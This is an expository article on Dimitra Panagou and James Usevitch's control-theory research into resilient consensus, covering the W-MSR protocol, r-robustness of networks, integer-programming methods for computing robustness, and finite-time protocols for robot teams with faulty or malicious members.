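# Dimitra Panagou and James Usevitch on resilient consensus and the r-robustness of networks

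## Agreement among agents when some misbehave

Dimitra Panagou is a control theorist at the University of Michigan, and James Usevitch was her doctoral student until 2021. They study groups of robots, vehicles, sensors or computers that have to settle on a common value even though some members are faulty or under an attacker's control. Each member, called an agent, holds a value (such as a heading or a temperature reading), sends it to certain other agents, and updates it from what it receives. In *Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, Usevitch and Panagou divide their research into ways of analysing whether a network has enough of the right links to tolerate misbehaving agents, and control methods that work on such networks.

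Many group tasks require agreement. Robots need to agree on where to meet, vehicles in formation need a common reference position, and sensors that measure the same quantity with some error need a joint estimate. Usevitch's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Advancements in Adversarially-Resilient Consensus and Safety-Critical Control for Multi-Agent Networks*, gives two reasons to expect some agents to misbehave. A system with very many agents will inevitably contain some that fail, and attackers have already targeted machines of this kind, including an RQ-170 military drone in 2011 and several models of consumer car.

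The standard way to reach agreement without a central computer is repeated averaging. At each time step every agent replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and the values it has just received:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here j runs over agent i itself and its in-neighbours, the agents from which i receives information. The weights add up to 1, and each is at least some fixed positive number α. On a network that does not change, the values then converge to a common value exactly when at least one agent's information can reach all the others, directly or through other agents.

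When agents reach agreement by averaging, a single stuck agent can pull all the others to its value. Suppose four temperature sensors, each linked to all the others, read 18, 20, 22 and 40 degrees, and the one at 40 is broken and never changes. At each step, the other three replace their values with the average of all four. They move to 25, then 28.75, then 31.56, closing a quarter of the remaining gap to 40 each time, and reach 39.9 after twenty steps. An attacker who controls one agent can therefore choose the group's final value by holding that agent's value fixed.

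### From the Byzantine generals to local rules

Computer scientists encountered this problem first. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed the Byzantine generals problem, in which several processors must agree on a value sent by a leading processor even though some of them have stopped working or deliberately send false information. Their algorithms reach exact agreement in a finite number of steps. But Usevitch points out that they need either signed messages or agents that know the layout of the whole network, including several separate paths from themselves to every other agent. These requirements are hard to meet in a large network whose links change over time.

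Other researchers gave up exact agreement to get a simpler rule. In 1986 Danny Dolev and colleagues had each processor discard the F largest and F smallest values it received and average a selection of the rest. Their method assumed that every processor was linked to every other. In 1994 Roger Kieckhafer and Mohammad Azadmanesh generalised it into a family of algorithms called Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or MSR. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) answered most of the question of which incomplete networks such a rule works on, for agents that know only the values their in-neighbours send them. Nitin Vaidya, Lewis Tseng and Guanfeng Liang had independently found a closely related condition for one type of adversary in 2012.

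### Adversary models

A normal agent follows the prescribed protocol and reports its true value. A malicious agent updates its value arbitrarily but sends the same value to all its neighbours. A Byzantine agent behaves arbitrarily and may also send different values to different neighbours. Which model is realistic depends largely on the hardware. The malicious model fits agents that broadcast by radio or observe one another with sensors, because all of an agent's neighbours then receive the same information. Byzantine behaviour is possible when agents send separate messages over separate channels. Every malicious agent also meets the Byzantine definition, so a guarantee against Byzantine agents covers malicious ones. In both models, misbehaving agents may collude and may know the entire network, while normal agents do not know which of their in-neighbours misbehave.

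No protocol can tolerate unlimited misbehaviour, so the theory assumes a bound on the number of misbehaving agents. The F-total bound allows at most F in the whole network, while the F-local bound allows at most F among the in-neighbours of each normal agent. In a network of a thousand sensors, a 1-total bound permits one misbehaving sensor, whereas a 1-local bound may permit dozens, provided that no normal sensor receives values from more than one of them. The local bound therefore suits large networks, where a small limit on the total would be hard to justify. For mobile robots with short-range radios, Usevitch usually prefers the F-total bound, because hostile robots could gather around a single normal one and violate the local bound.

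Resilient consensus requires that, whatever the misbehaving agents do, the normal agents' values converge to a common value and never leave the interval between their lowest and highest initial values. LeBlanc and colleagues call the second requirement a safety condition because they have in mind processes in which engineers know that interval to be safe.

### The W-MSR protocol

The protocol that LeBlanc's group analysed is Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. Every normal agent works with the same number F, and at each time step it does the following:

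1. It collects the values of its in-neighbours and sorts them.
2. Of the values strictly above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Of the values strictly below its own, it discards the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and whatever is left, again with weights of at least α that add up to 1.

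In the earlier example of four sensors, with F = 1 and equal weights, the sensor at 18 receives 20, 22 and 40. It discards 40, has nothing lower to discard, and averages 18, 20 and 22 to get 20. The sensors at 20 and 22 each discard 40 from above and 18 from below, then average 20 and 22 to get 21. The working sensors are now at 20, 21 and 21. After another step they are at 20.67, 21 and 21, and they converge to 21. The result would be the same if the broken sensor showed 400.

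Two of the five values discarded in that first step were correct readings. The protocol ignores extreme values, whoever sent them, without identifying the faulty sensor, so it needs little computation. This also leaves the faulty sensor some influence, since the three working sensors would have averaged 20 on their own. LeBlanc and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation of 14 agents whose starting values lay between 0 and 1. The malicious agent was the one with the most links. Under plain averaging, it drove the others outside the range of their starting values and prevented agreement. Under W-MSR, the others agreed on a value inside that range, but the malicious agent could still have steered them to any point in it by starting there and never changing its value. The guarantee is therefore that the outcome lies within the range of the normal agents' starting values, which is less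 informative when that range is wide. In a second run, the researchers deleted about half of the links at random in nine out of every ten time steps, which slowed agreement under W-MSR but did not prevent it.

The safety half of resilient consensus holds on any network, provided the bound on misbehaving agents holds. An agent receives at most F values above every normal value, so these are all among the F largest and the agent discards them. It discards values below every normal value in the same way. The values it keeps lie between the lowest and highest current normal values, and so does any average of them.

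The agents use a trimmed average instead of the median because bringing their medians together would require considerably more links. On an incomplete network, each agent sees a different selection of values and so computes a different median. Usevitch explains that if every agent received every value, the median would be the better choice, since it resists outliers better.

### Robustness and connectivity

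Agreement, unlike safety, depends on which agents are linked. Usevitch describes a network of two groups in which every agent has links to and from all the others in its group, and p one-to-one links run from each group to the other. If each group has p agents, every agent has exactly one in-neighbour in the other group. Suppose one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, and all agents run W-MSR with F = 1 and none misbehaves. Each agent in the first group receives 0 from the rest of its group and a single 1 from the other group, which it discards because it is the only value above its own. Each agent in the second group discards its single 0 in the same way. No agent's value ever changes, so the two groups never agree. Plain averaging, which is W-MSR with F = 0, would have brought them to agreement.

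This network is strong by the usual measure, connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects it. Here that number is p. Earlier work had shown that with connectivity of at least 2F + 1, normal agents can reach agreement despite F malicious ones, if they know enough about the network's paths. With p = 100, they could tolerate 49 malicious agents, yet W-MSR with F = 1 fails on the same network even when no agent is malicious. Connectivity counts separate paths, which may run through many intermediaries, but an agent running W-MSR uses only values it receives directly, and it needs several from outside its own group at once.

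LeBlanc's group therefore introduced a different property, in two steps:

- A nonempty set of agents is **r-reachable** if at least one agent in it has r or more in-neighbours outside the set.
- A network of two or more agents is **r-robust** if, for every two nonempty sets of agents with no member in common, at least one of the two is r-reachable.

The two sets can be of any size and need not together cover the whole network. If the sets are the two groups in the example above, no agent in either set has more than one in-neighbour outside it. Neither set is therefore 2-reachable, so the network is at most 1-robust however large p is.

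An r-robust network has connectivity of at least r when the direction of its links is ignored. But a network with connectivity r need not be r-robust, and a less connected network can be more robust than a more connected one. LeBlanc and colleagues give a network of eight agents with connectivity 5 that is not 3-robust, and another with connectivity 3 that is 3-robust. A network of n agents can be at most n/2-robust (rounding up), and a network in which everyone has links to and from everyone else reaches that maximum. The lowest level, 1-robustness, is the same as the condition under which plain averaging works. Determining a network's robustness requires examining pairs of sets, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents, and this difficulty prompted much of Usevitch and Panagou's own work.

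### How much robustness W-MSR needs

A counting argument shows that (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for agreement under the F-local bound. Suppose a network has this property but its normal agents never agree. By the safety argument, the highest normal value never rises and the lowest never falls, so the two must converge to different limits. Once both are close to their limits, let one set contain the normal agents with values near the upper limit and another contain those near the lower limit. These sets are disjoint, so one of them, say the upper one, contains an agent with at least 2F + 1 in-neighbours outside it.

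At most F of those in-neighbours misbehave. The other F + 1 or more are normal agents outside the top set, so their values are lower than the agent's. The agent discards at most F of the values below its own, so at least one of these normal values remains and enters the average with a weight of at least α. If M is the highest normal value and v is the normal value that remains, the agent's new value is at most (1 − α)M + αv. This is lower than M by at least α(M − v), so the agent drops out of the top set. The dividing lines are shifted slightly at each step so that no normal agent enters either set, and the argument repeats. After at most as many steps as there are normal agents, one set is empty. Either the highest normal value has then fallen below the level at which it was assumed to settle, or the lowest has risen above its own assumed level, which is a contradiction.

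In the accepted manuscript of their paper, LeBlanc and colleagues construct, for every F, a 2F-robust network on which W-MSR fails. When F = 1, the failure involves an agent with just two in-neighbours, one malicious and one normal. The malicious one copies the agent's own low value, and the normal one sends a higher value, which the agent discards, so the agent's value never changes. A second agent is held at a high value in the same way, so the two never agree. Some other networks that are less than (2F + 1)-robust may still work. The researchers proved that (F + 1)-robustness is necessary, but whether W-MSR works on a network between the two levels depends on that network's layout.

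For malicious agents under the F-total bound there is no such gap, but the exact condition calls for a finer property. Take two nonempty sets of agents with no member in common, and in each set count the agents that have at least r in-neighbours outside that set. A network is **(r, s)-robust** if, for every such pair of sets, at least one of these statements is true:

- every agent in the first set counts;
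- every agent in the second set counts;
- the two counts add up to at least s.

When s = 1, (r, s)-robustness is ordinary r-robustness. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that if the whole network contains at most F malicious agents, W-MSR achieves resilient consensus if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust.

The sufficiency proof again compares a top set with a bottom set, but now the sets include malicious agents, sorted by the values they send. A Byzantine agent can send several values at once, so it could not be sorted this way. If at least F + 1 agents in the two sets each have F + 1 in-neighbours outside their own set, at least one of those agents is normal, because only F are malicious. That agent discards at most F of the outside values, so it keeps at least one and moves inward. This holds even if a malicious agent sent the surviving value, because the value still lies further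 in.

To see why the property is necessary, suppose that the network lacks it. Then there are two sets of agents in which at most F agents in total have F + 1 in-neighbours outside their own set, and each set contains at least one agent that does not. An attacker takes over the agents that do and keeps their values fixed, with one set at a low value and the other at a high one. The remaining normal agents in the two sets discard every value from outside their set and never change their own. This attack depends on which agents the attacker controls. On one of the paper's example networks, an attacker who controls agents 5 and 6 can prevent agreement, but the normal agents still agree if the attacker controls agents 1 and 4.

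Against Byzantine agents, the condition applies to the network that remains after removing the misbehaving agents and their links. The conditions for W-MSR on an unchanging network are as follows.

| Misbehaving agents | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, F-total | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust |
| Malicious, F-local | (F + 1)-robust | (2F + 1)-robust |
| Byzantine, F-total or F-local | normal agents' own network (F + 1)-robust | normal agents' own network (F + 1)-robust |

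A designer cannot know in advance which agents will turn out to be Byzantine. But if the whole network is (2F + 1)-robust, removing up to F in-neighbours from each normal agent still leaves it (F + 1)-robust, so (2F + 1)-robustness is a single target for every row that involves the F-local bound or Byzantine agents. The robustness of a network of n agents is at most n/2, rounded up, so this target requires at least 4F + 1 agents, or five when F = 1, even with every possible link in place. The (F + 1, F + 1) condition requires only 2F + 1 agents, and the four sensors satisfy it for F = 1.

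### A computer-checked proof

Proofs of this kind are intricate, and an error in one would undermine every system that relies on it. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022), Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, including Panagou, rewrote the proof of the (F + 1, F + 1) theorem in Coq, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. They covered both directions of the theorem for malicious agents under the F-total bound on a fixed network. The work came to about 11,000 lines and took six person-months.

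The theorem was correct, but its statement was imprecise. The normal agents agree in every case, whatever the malicious agents and starting values, if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. The 2013 version could be read as applying this condition to each particular case separately, which is false because the agents on a poorly linked network may happen to start in agreement. Tekriwal and colleagues also found that the original sufficiency proof dealt only with the third of the three alternatives in the definition of (r, s)-robustness, where the counts add up to at least s. They supplied the missing argument for the other two, in which every agent in a set has enough outside in-neighbours, so it suffices to show that the set contains a normal agent.

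Their proof treats values as exact real numbers, whereas an actual robot rounds them. They leave finite-precision arithmetic, verifying running code, and networks whose links change to future work. They did not check the F-local and Byzantine theorems, including the counting argument for 2F + 1, so these rest on proofs written by hand.

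## Calculating how robust a network is

An engineer who wants to rely on W-MSR needs to know r_max, the largest r for which the network is r-robust. An r-robust network is also robust at every lower level, so r_max determines which values of F meet the (2F + 1) condition.

The definition suggests a direct method, which is to check every pair of sets it covers. The difficulty is the number of pairs. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide k agents into two nonempty sets, and C(n, k) ways to choose those k agents from a network of n. The total is therefore

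R(n) = Σₖ C(n, k)(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1), with k running from 2 to n

Four agents give 25 pairs, seven give 966, and fifteen give about 7.1 million. With 25 agents there are about 424 billion, and each further agent roughly triples the number.

A much faster method is unlikely to exist. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram proved in *A Notion of Robustness in Complex Networks* that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for every r of 2 or more. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is a pair of sets, neither of which is r-reachable. Nobody knows of similarly short evidence for a "yes". "Complete" means that every other problem in coNP translates into this one, so a fast method for r-robustness would yield fast methods for all of them, which most computer scientists think impossible. On a network with two-way links, the case r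 = 1 is easy because it only requires the network to be connected.

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues translate a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a set of three-term clauses, and solving it means making every clause contain at least one true and one false term. They build two large, fully linked blocks of agents, one for "true" and one for "false", and attach smaller groups that stand for the variables and clauses. The network contains two sets of agents that violate robustness exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Such networks are contrived, and in the same paper they show that for any fixed r, the share of all n-agent networks that are r-robust approaches 100% as n grows, though this doesn't guarantee that a particular network is r-robust.

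LeBlanc and Koutsoukos (2013), in *Algorithms for Determining Network Robustness*, gave the first algorithm for calculating robustness, an exhaustive search called DetermineRobustness. It starts from the highest possible values of r and s and checks pairs of disjoint node sets one by one. Whenever a pair fails the (r, s) test, the algorithm lowers s until the pair passes. If s reaches 0, it lowers r by one and resets s to n. The values of r and s after the last pair give the network's robustness.

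Until the search finishes, it gives only an upper bound on r_max. If a pair fails, r_max must be below the level tested, but a pass doesn't rule out a failure among the remaining pairs. Safety requires a lower bound, because knowing that r_max is at most 6 does not show that the network can tolerate even one misbehaving agent.

### Networks designed to be robust

One way to avoid the problem is to choose a network whose robustness follows from its design. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, number the agents around a circle and have each one send its value to the next k agents. The circle describes only the links, so the agents can be anywhere in space. In such a k-circulant digraph, r_max is at least k/2, rounded up, however many agents there are.

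To see why, suppose that neither of two sets is r-reachable. Somewhere on the circle, an agent i from one set precedes an agent j from the other, with no member of either set between them. At most r − 1 of j's k in-neighbours are outside j's set, so at least k − r + 1 are inside it. These all come before i, so they are also in-neighbours of i, and they are outside i's set. But i has at most r − 1 in-neighbours outside its set, so k − r + 1 ≤ r − 1, which means r is at least k/2 + 1. For any smaller r, at least one of the sets must be r-reachable.

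Choosing k = 4F + 1 therefore meets the (2F + 1) condition. For F = 1, a thousand agents need only 5,000 one-way links, compared with 999,000 if every agent sends to every other. Usevitch and Panagou simulated 15 agents with k = 6. Two agents misbehaved, but no agent received messages from both, and the normal agents reached agreement.

A designer may instead want as much robustness as a given number of agents allows. Lee and Panagou (2024), in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*, worked out the fewest two-way links that this takes:

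- With 2r − 1 agents, r-robustness requires 3r(r − 1)/2 links. To build such a network, link r − 1 agents to everyone and join the other r in a tree, a connected network without loops.
- With 2r agents, it requires (r(3r − 2) + 2)/2 links, rounded down. Here r agents link to everyone, except that some of them, taken in separate pairs, omit the link to their partner.

Thirteen agents can be 7-robust with 63 of the 78 possible links, and fourteen with 67 of 91. As the network grows, the proportion of possible links needed for maximum robustness approaches three-quarters, even in the sparsest design.

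Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, extended the work to (r, s)-robustness, with r and s both equal to n/2, rounded up. This is the level at which W-MSR tolerates the most malicious agents. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos report that when n is odd, only the complete network reaches this level, so no edges can be left out.

### Robustness as an integer program

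Designs like these help only where someone can choose the links. The links between robots with short-range radios depend on the robots' positions, so their operators have to calculate the robustness of the resulting network. Usevitch and Panagou (2018), in *Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, rewrote this calculation as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Good general-purpose software for such problems already exists.

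For any set S, let R(S) be the largest number of outside in-neighbours that any agent in S has. The set is r-reachable for every r up to R(S). A pair of sets passes the robustness test up to the larger of R(S₁) and R(S₂), and the network is only as robust as its worst pair:

r_max = min max(R(S₁), R(S₂)), where the minimum is over all pairs of nonempty sets with no member in common

The next step is to express this in numbers. A vector b with n entries describes S: entry j is 1 if agent j belongs to S and 0 if it does not. The links go into a table with n rows and n columns, the Laplacian matrix L. Row j has the number of j's in-neighbours in column j, −1 in the column of each in-neighbour, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying row j by b gives

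Lⱼb = (number of j's in-neighbours) × bⱼ − (number of j's in-neighbours in S)

The jth entry of Lb is the number of j's in-neighbours outside S if j is in S, and zero or negative otherwise. The largest entry of Lb is therefore R(S).

With vectors b¹ and b² for the two sets, r_max is the smallest possible value of the largest entry in Lb¹ and Lb². Taking a maximum is not a linear operation, so Usevitch and Panagou add a variable t that must be at least as large as every entry. The program is to minimise t subject to these constraints:

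- every entry of Lb¹ and Lb² is at most t, and t is at least 0;
- b¹ + b² is at most 1 in every position, so no agent belongs to both sets;
- the entries of b¹ add up to between 1 and n − 1, as do those of b², so neither set is empty;
- every entry of b¹ and b² is 0 or 1.

Because the solver makes t as small as it can, t ends up equal to the largest entry.

Take a ring of four agents with two-way links, in which agent 1 exchanges values with 2 and 4, agent 2 with 1 and 3, and so on. The Laplacian is

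| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **2** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **4** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

If the sets are the ring's opposite pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4}, then b¹ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and Lb¹ = (2, −2, 2, −2), so t must be at least 2. If they are the adjacent pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}, then Lb¹ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and Lb² = (−1, −1, 1, 1), so t can be as low as 1. In a connected network, at least one of the sets must receive something from outside, so t cannot be 0 and r_max = 1.

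### Stopping early

Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let the entries of b¹ and b² be fractions, which makes the problem easy. Removing a restriction cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a lower bound on r_max. The solver then fixes one entry at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, solves both easier problems, and repeats. The best whole-number solution so far gives an upper bound, and the lowest value among unfinished branches gives a lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has found r_max.

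The lower bound lets an engineer stop the calculation early. To tolerate F = 2 under the F-local bound, a network must be 5-robust, so the engineer can stop once the solver has certified that r_max is at least 5, even if the true value is 8. With the exhaustive search, the engineer would have to wait until every pair had been checked.

The bound starts at 0 for every network, because setting each entry of b¹ and b² to one half satisfies all the constraints and makes every entry of Lb¹ and Lb² 0. The solver then has to raise the bound by branching or adding constraints. Usevitch and Panagou left the question of how quickly it rises to future work.

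Usevitch and Panagou (2019), in *Determining r- and (r, s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, also give two programs that need less computation, with n binary variables instead of 2n. The first gives a lower bound on r_max. Two disjoint sets cannot both contain more than half the agents, so every pair includes a set of at most n/2 agents. The smallest R(S) among such sets therefore cannot exceed r_max. The second gives an upper bound by considering only pairs that together cover the whole network, so b² is 1 − b¹ and a single vector describes both sets. On the ring of four, both bounds equal 1, so r_max is exactly 1.

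### Finding s and the largest tolerable F

For malicious agents under the F-total bound, the exact condition is (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness, and r_max alone does not determine whether a network meets it. Usevitch and Panagou give an example of a four-agent network that is 2-robust but not (2, 2)-robust, so it does not meet the condition even for F = 1.

Their second program takes a fixed r and finds the largest s for which the network is (r, s)-robust. Since a single pair can prove that a network lacks this property, the program looks for the smallest s at which some pair fails, and the answer is one less. Besides b¹ and b², it uses vectors y¹ and y² to mark the agents that have at least r in-neighbours outside their own set. The constraint that does the marking is

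Lb − ny ≤ r − 1, in every row

An agent with r or more outside in-neighbours violates this unless its entry in y is 1, which subtracts n from the left-hand side. Three further constraints make the pair fail all three alternatives in the definition: the first set has at least one unmarked agent, the second set does too, and there are at most s − 1 marks in total. If no pair satisfies all these constraints for any s up to n, the network is (r, s)-robust for every s.

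To find the largest tolerable F, the procedure starts with r = r_max and calculates the largest s for which the network is (r, s)-robust. If s is at least r, the network is (r, r)-robust and F = r − 1. Otherwise, the procedure lowers r by one and repeats the calculation.

### Tests on random networks

In the 2018 paper, the integer program and the exhaustive search gave the same r_max for every network of 7 to 15 agents that the researchers analysed with both methods. The integer program was faster on average for networks of more than eight agents, and the researchers ran it on networks of up to 30 agents.

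The 2019 tests were larger. They covered four families of random networks:

- two-way links, each present with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8;
- one-way links with the same probabilities;
- networks in which each agent sends to 3, 4 or 5 others chosen at random;
- networks in which each agent receives from 3, 4 or 5 others chosen at random.

Usevitch and Panagou generated 100 networks for each setting and size. They ran the integer programs on 16,800 networks of 7 to 25 agents, and the exhaustive search on the 10,800 with 15 or fewer. They used a desktop computer and allowed each integer-program calculation 1,000 seconds. The program for r_max always finished in time, but the combined calculation of r and s ran out of time on 62 networks, all with 21 to 25 agents and a link probability of 0.8.

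The exhaustive search was sometimes faster. With seven or eight agents there are at most 3,025 pairs of sets, and checking them all takes less time than setting up an optimisation problem, though both methods usually needed under a tenth of a second. The search also stops as soon as it finds two sets that receive nothing from outside, since r_max is then 0. On some networks where each agent sends to four others, the slowest runs of the integer program took much longer than the slowest exhaustive searches, and Usevitch and Panagou could not explain why.

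They say that their method does not reduce the theoretical complexity of the problem. Integer programs are also hard to solve in the worst case, and the time needed still grew exponentially in their tests. They hope that better software and hardware will help, and cite an estimate that improvements in both made mixed-integer optimisation 800 billion times faster in 25 years. But if the work triples with each added agent, as it does in the exhaustive search, a computer 800 billion times faster can handle only about 25 more agents in the same time.

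### Methods for larger networks

Exact calculation thus suits a team of a few dozen robots. For hundreds or thousands of agents, researchers have turned to approximations. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph*, proposed a test with a margin of error, εn, that grows with the number of agents n. The test always accepts a network that is (r + εn)-robust and, with a chosen probability such as two-thirds, rejects one that is not r-robust. At two-thirds, running the test five times reduces the chance of a wrong acceptance to below half a per cent. The test may accept or reject a network that falls between the two levels.

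The algorithm takes a random sample of agents, and the sample's size depends on the desired accuracy, not on n. It tries every way of dividing the sample among two sets and a remainder, and uses each division to estimate where the other agents would belong if the network had a weak pair of sets. This works because Yi and colleagues assume that every agent has more than 2r + εn in-neighbours, which makes small sets always r-reachable. Any weak pair must therefore consist of large sets, which a random sample can detect.

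For a fixed ε, the running time grows in proportion to the number of links, but it grows exponentially with 1/ε². The test may also reject a network that is much more robust than required. For example, if an engineer wants to certify that a network of 1,000 agents is 5-robust, with ε = 0.1, every agent must have more than 110 in-neighbours, and the test is certain to accept the network only if it is 105-robust. The method is therefore most useful for large, dense networks that are far more robust than they need to be.

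For networks with two-way links, a simpler lower bound on r_max is half the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, rounded up. A computer can find this eigenvalue quickly even for large networks, but the bound can be far too low. If each of 1,000 agents on a circle has two-way links with the five nearest agents on each side, the network contains a 5-circulant digraph and is at least 3-robust. The eigenvalue is about 0.002, so the bound guarantees only 1-robustness.

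In 2018, Guang Wang and colleagues used machine learning to predict r and s from other characteristics of a network. Usevitch and Panagou object that such predictions come with no guarantee, a serious drawback when the purpose is to certify safety. In 2025, Lee and Panagou wrote that exact algorithms still scaled poorly with the number of agents.

When robots move, their links change, and a calculation that takes minutes may be out of date before it ends. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) replaces the calculation with a count of each robot's neighbours. If every normal robot always has at least n/2 + F neighbours (rounding n/2 down), W-MSR achieves resilient consensus despite F malicious ones. The count is quick for a network of any size, but the condition requires many neighbours. For F = 1, each of 1,000 robots would need 501, whereas the circle with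 five links on either side also tolerates one malicious robot and needs only ten.

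## Reaching agreement in finite time

W-MSR brings the normal agents' values closer and closer together, but the values may never become equal. In the four-sensor example, the three working sensors' readings differ by 1 degree after the first step. The gap then shrinks to a third of its size at every step, to 0.33, 0.11 and so on, but never reaches zero. This is asymptotic agreement, and *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) defines resilient consensus this way.

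This is often good enough. Vehicles that need the same heading to within one degree can proceed once their headings differ by less than that, provided that someone can calculate when this will happen. A time limit matters when one stage of a task has to finish before the next begins, for example when robots must be in formation before they enter a narrow passage. An attacker can then disrupt the task just by delaying agreement for long enough. In *Strategic Attacks on Finite-Time Consensus* (Akgün, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025), the malicious agents try to cause as much disagreement as possible within a limited period.

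Robots move continuously, and LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks*, studied a continuous-time counterpart of W-MSR called the Adversarial Robust Consensus Protocol, or ARC-P. Each agent discards extreme values, as in W-MSR, then changes its own value at a speed equal to the weighted sum of its differences from the remaining values. The speed falls as the differences shrink, so the gap never fully closes in finite time. Usevitch, Garg and Panagou (2018), in *Finite-Time Resilient Formation Control with Bounded Inputs*, wrote that they also knew of no proven convergence rate for ARC-P. Without one, an engineer cannot calculate when the gap will be small enough.

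Agreement can be reached in finite time if the speed falls more slowly than the gap. If a gap x closes at speed x, it never reaches zero. If it closes at speed √x, a gap of 1 disappears after 2 time units, and at a constant speed of 1 it disappears after 1 time unit. The 2018 controller uses a fractional power, like the square root, and Usevitch and Panagou's later protocol uses a constant speed.

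### The 2018 formation controller

The 2018 controller moves robots into a formation around a reference point set by a group of leaders. Each robot has an assigned offset from this point. Subtracting the offset from the robot's position gives where the reference point would be if the robot were already in place. The formation is complete when this calculation gives the leaders' reference point for every normal robot.

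These points have two or more coordinates, so a robot cannot sort them from lowest to highest. It measures how far each in-neighbour's point is from its own and discards the F farthest. It then moves in the average direction of the rest, each of which exerts a pull equal to its distance raised to a power between 0 and 1. The robot's speed has a limit, whereas most earlier resilient protocols were designed without one.

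The method doesn't require any particular robot to be trustworthy, and even leaders may be under an attacker's control. An earlier finite-time method by Franceschelli, Giua and Pisano required a set of agents that never misbehave, and misbehaving agents could link only to members of that set.

In exchange, the network must be what Usevitch and colleagues call a resilient directed acyclic graph. The leaders form the first layer, and robots in each later layer receive information only from earlier layers. Every follower needs at least 3F + 1 in-neighbours. After it discards F of them, at least 2F + 1 remain, and at most F of those misbehave, so most are normal.

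For a robot in the second layer, all the normal in-neighbours are leaders with the same reference point. Any misbehaving in-neighbour that the filter does not remove is no farther from the robot than that point, so its pull is no stronger than a normal leader's. The normal majority therefore brings the robot to the leaders' point in finite time. Once the whole layer has arrived, the same argument applies to the next layer, so the total time is at most the sum of the layers' time limits. Robots in later layers may move the wrong way until the layer before them has arrived.

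Each robot updates its list of discarded in-neighbours only at fixed intervals, so a misbehaving agent could show the correct point at one update and then pull the robot away before the next. To prevent this, the controller also keeps a robot still whenever at most F of its in-neighbours disagree with it.

Usevitch and colleagues simulated 80 robots in five layers of 16, with F = 5. Five robots in each layer misbehaved, 25 in all, including five leaders. The normal robots still formed a circle with a radius of 10 metres, and each layer converged before the next. When the researchers applied the same filter in discrete time steps, they could prove only exponential convergence, in which the gap shrinks quickly but need not reach zero.

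### The Finite-Time Resilient Consensus Protocol

The formation controller makes followers agree with leaders. *Resilient Finite-Time Consensus* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2020) returns to the problem without leaders, in which the agents have to settle on a value among themselves. In its Finite-Time Resilient Consensus Protocol (FTRC-P), every normal agent uses the W-MSR rule to discard extreme values, but does so at every moment. It then subtracts its own value from each remaining value and adds up the differences. Its value rises at speed α if the total is positive, falls at speed α if the total is negative, and stays the same if the total is zero.

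As a formula, the rate of change of agent i's value is

uᵢ = α sign(Σⱼ [g(xⱼ) − g(xᵢ)])

Here j runs over the in-neighbours whose values agent i has kept, and the sign function gives 1, 0 or −1. The speed α is a design choice, unrelated to the minimum weight α in W-MSR. The function g can be any strictly increasing function that all the agents share, and they send g(x) instead of x. Since g preserves order, it does not affect which values an agent discards, but it can affect the sign of the total and therefore the value the group settles on.

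If g(x) = x and F = 1, an agent at 20 that receives 18, 22, 25 and 40 discards 18 and 40. The remaining differences are 2 and 5, so its value rises at speed α. It would rise at the same speed if the differences were 0.002 and 0.005.

Usevitch and Panagou prove that the normal agents reach exactly the same value in finite time, without ever leaving the range of their starting values, if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and the misbehaving agents, which may be Byzantine, satisfy the F-local bound.

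### Signals that switch infinitely often

The proof must address a difficulty that earlier work excluded by assumption. In continuous time, a protocol specifies each agent's velocity, and the agent's path solves the resulting differential equation. If the velocity jumps only occasionally, the equation can be solved piece by piece between the jumps. But a misbehaving agent can make its signal jump arbitrarily often, and each jump may change which values its neighbours discard.

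LeBlanc and colleagues therefore assumed that misbehaving agents send continuous signals, because normal agents' values never jump and a jump could expose the sender. The 2018 formation controller relies on the same assumption. But a jump can expose the sender only if something checks for jumps, and neither ARC-P nor FTRC-P includes such a check. Other researchers had assumed a minimum time between switches.

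A proof covering arbitrary signals cannot assume a minimum time between switches. Usevitch and Panagou give an extreme counterexample, which no real transmitter could produce, in which an attacker sends one value whenever the time t is rational and a different value whenever t is irrational. Every interval of time, however short, contains both kinds of number, so the signal is not constant over any interval.

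They solve this by replacing the differential equation with a differential inclusion, which gives a set of permitted velocities at each moment instead of a single velocity. A path is a solution if its velocity belongs to this set at all times, except at moments that add up to zero time. Whatever the attacker sends, FTRC-P gives every normal agent a velocity of −α, 0 or α, so the permitted set is a box in which each agent's velocity can be anything from −α to α. The box is the same at all times and for all signals, and a standard theorem guarantees that an inclusion of this kind has solutions.

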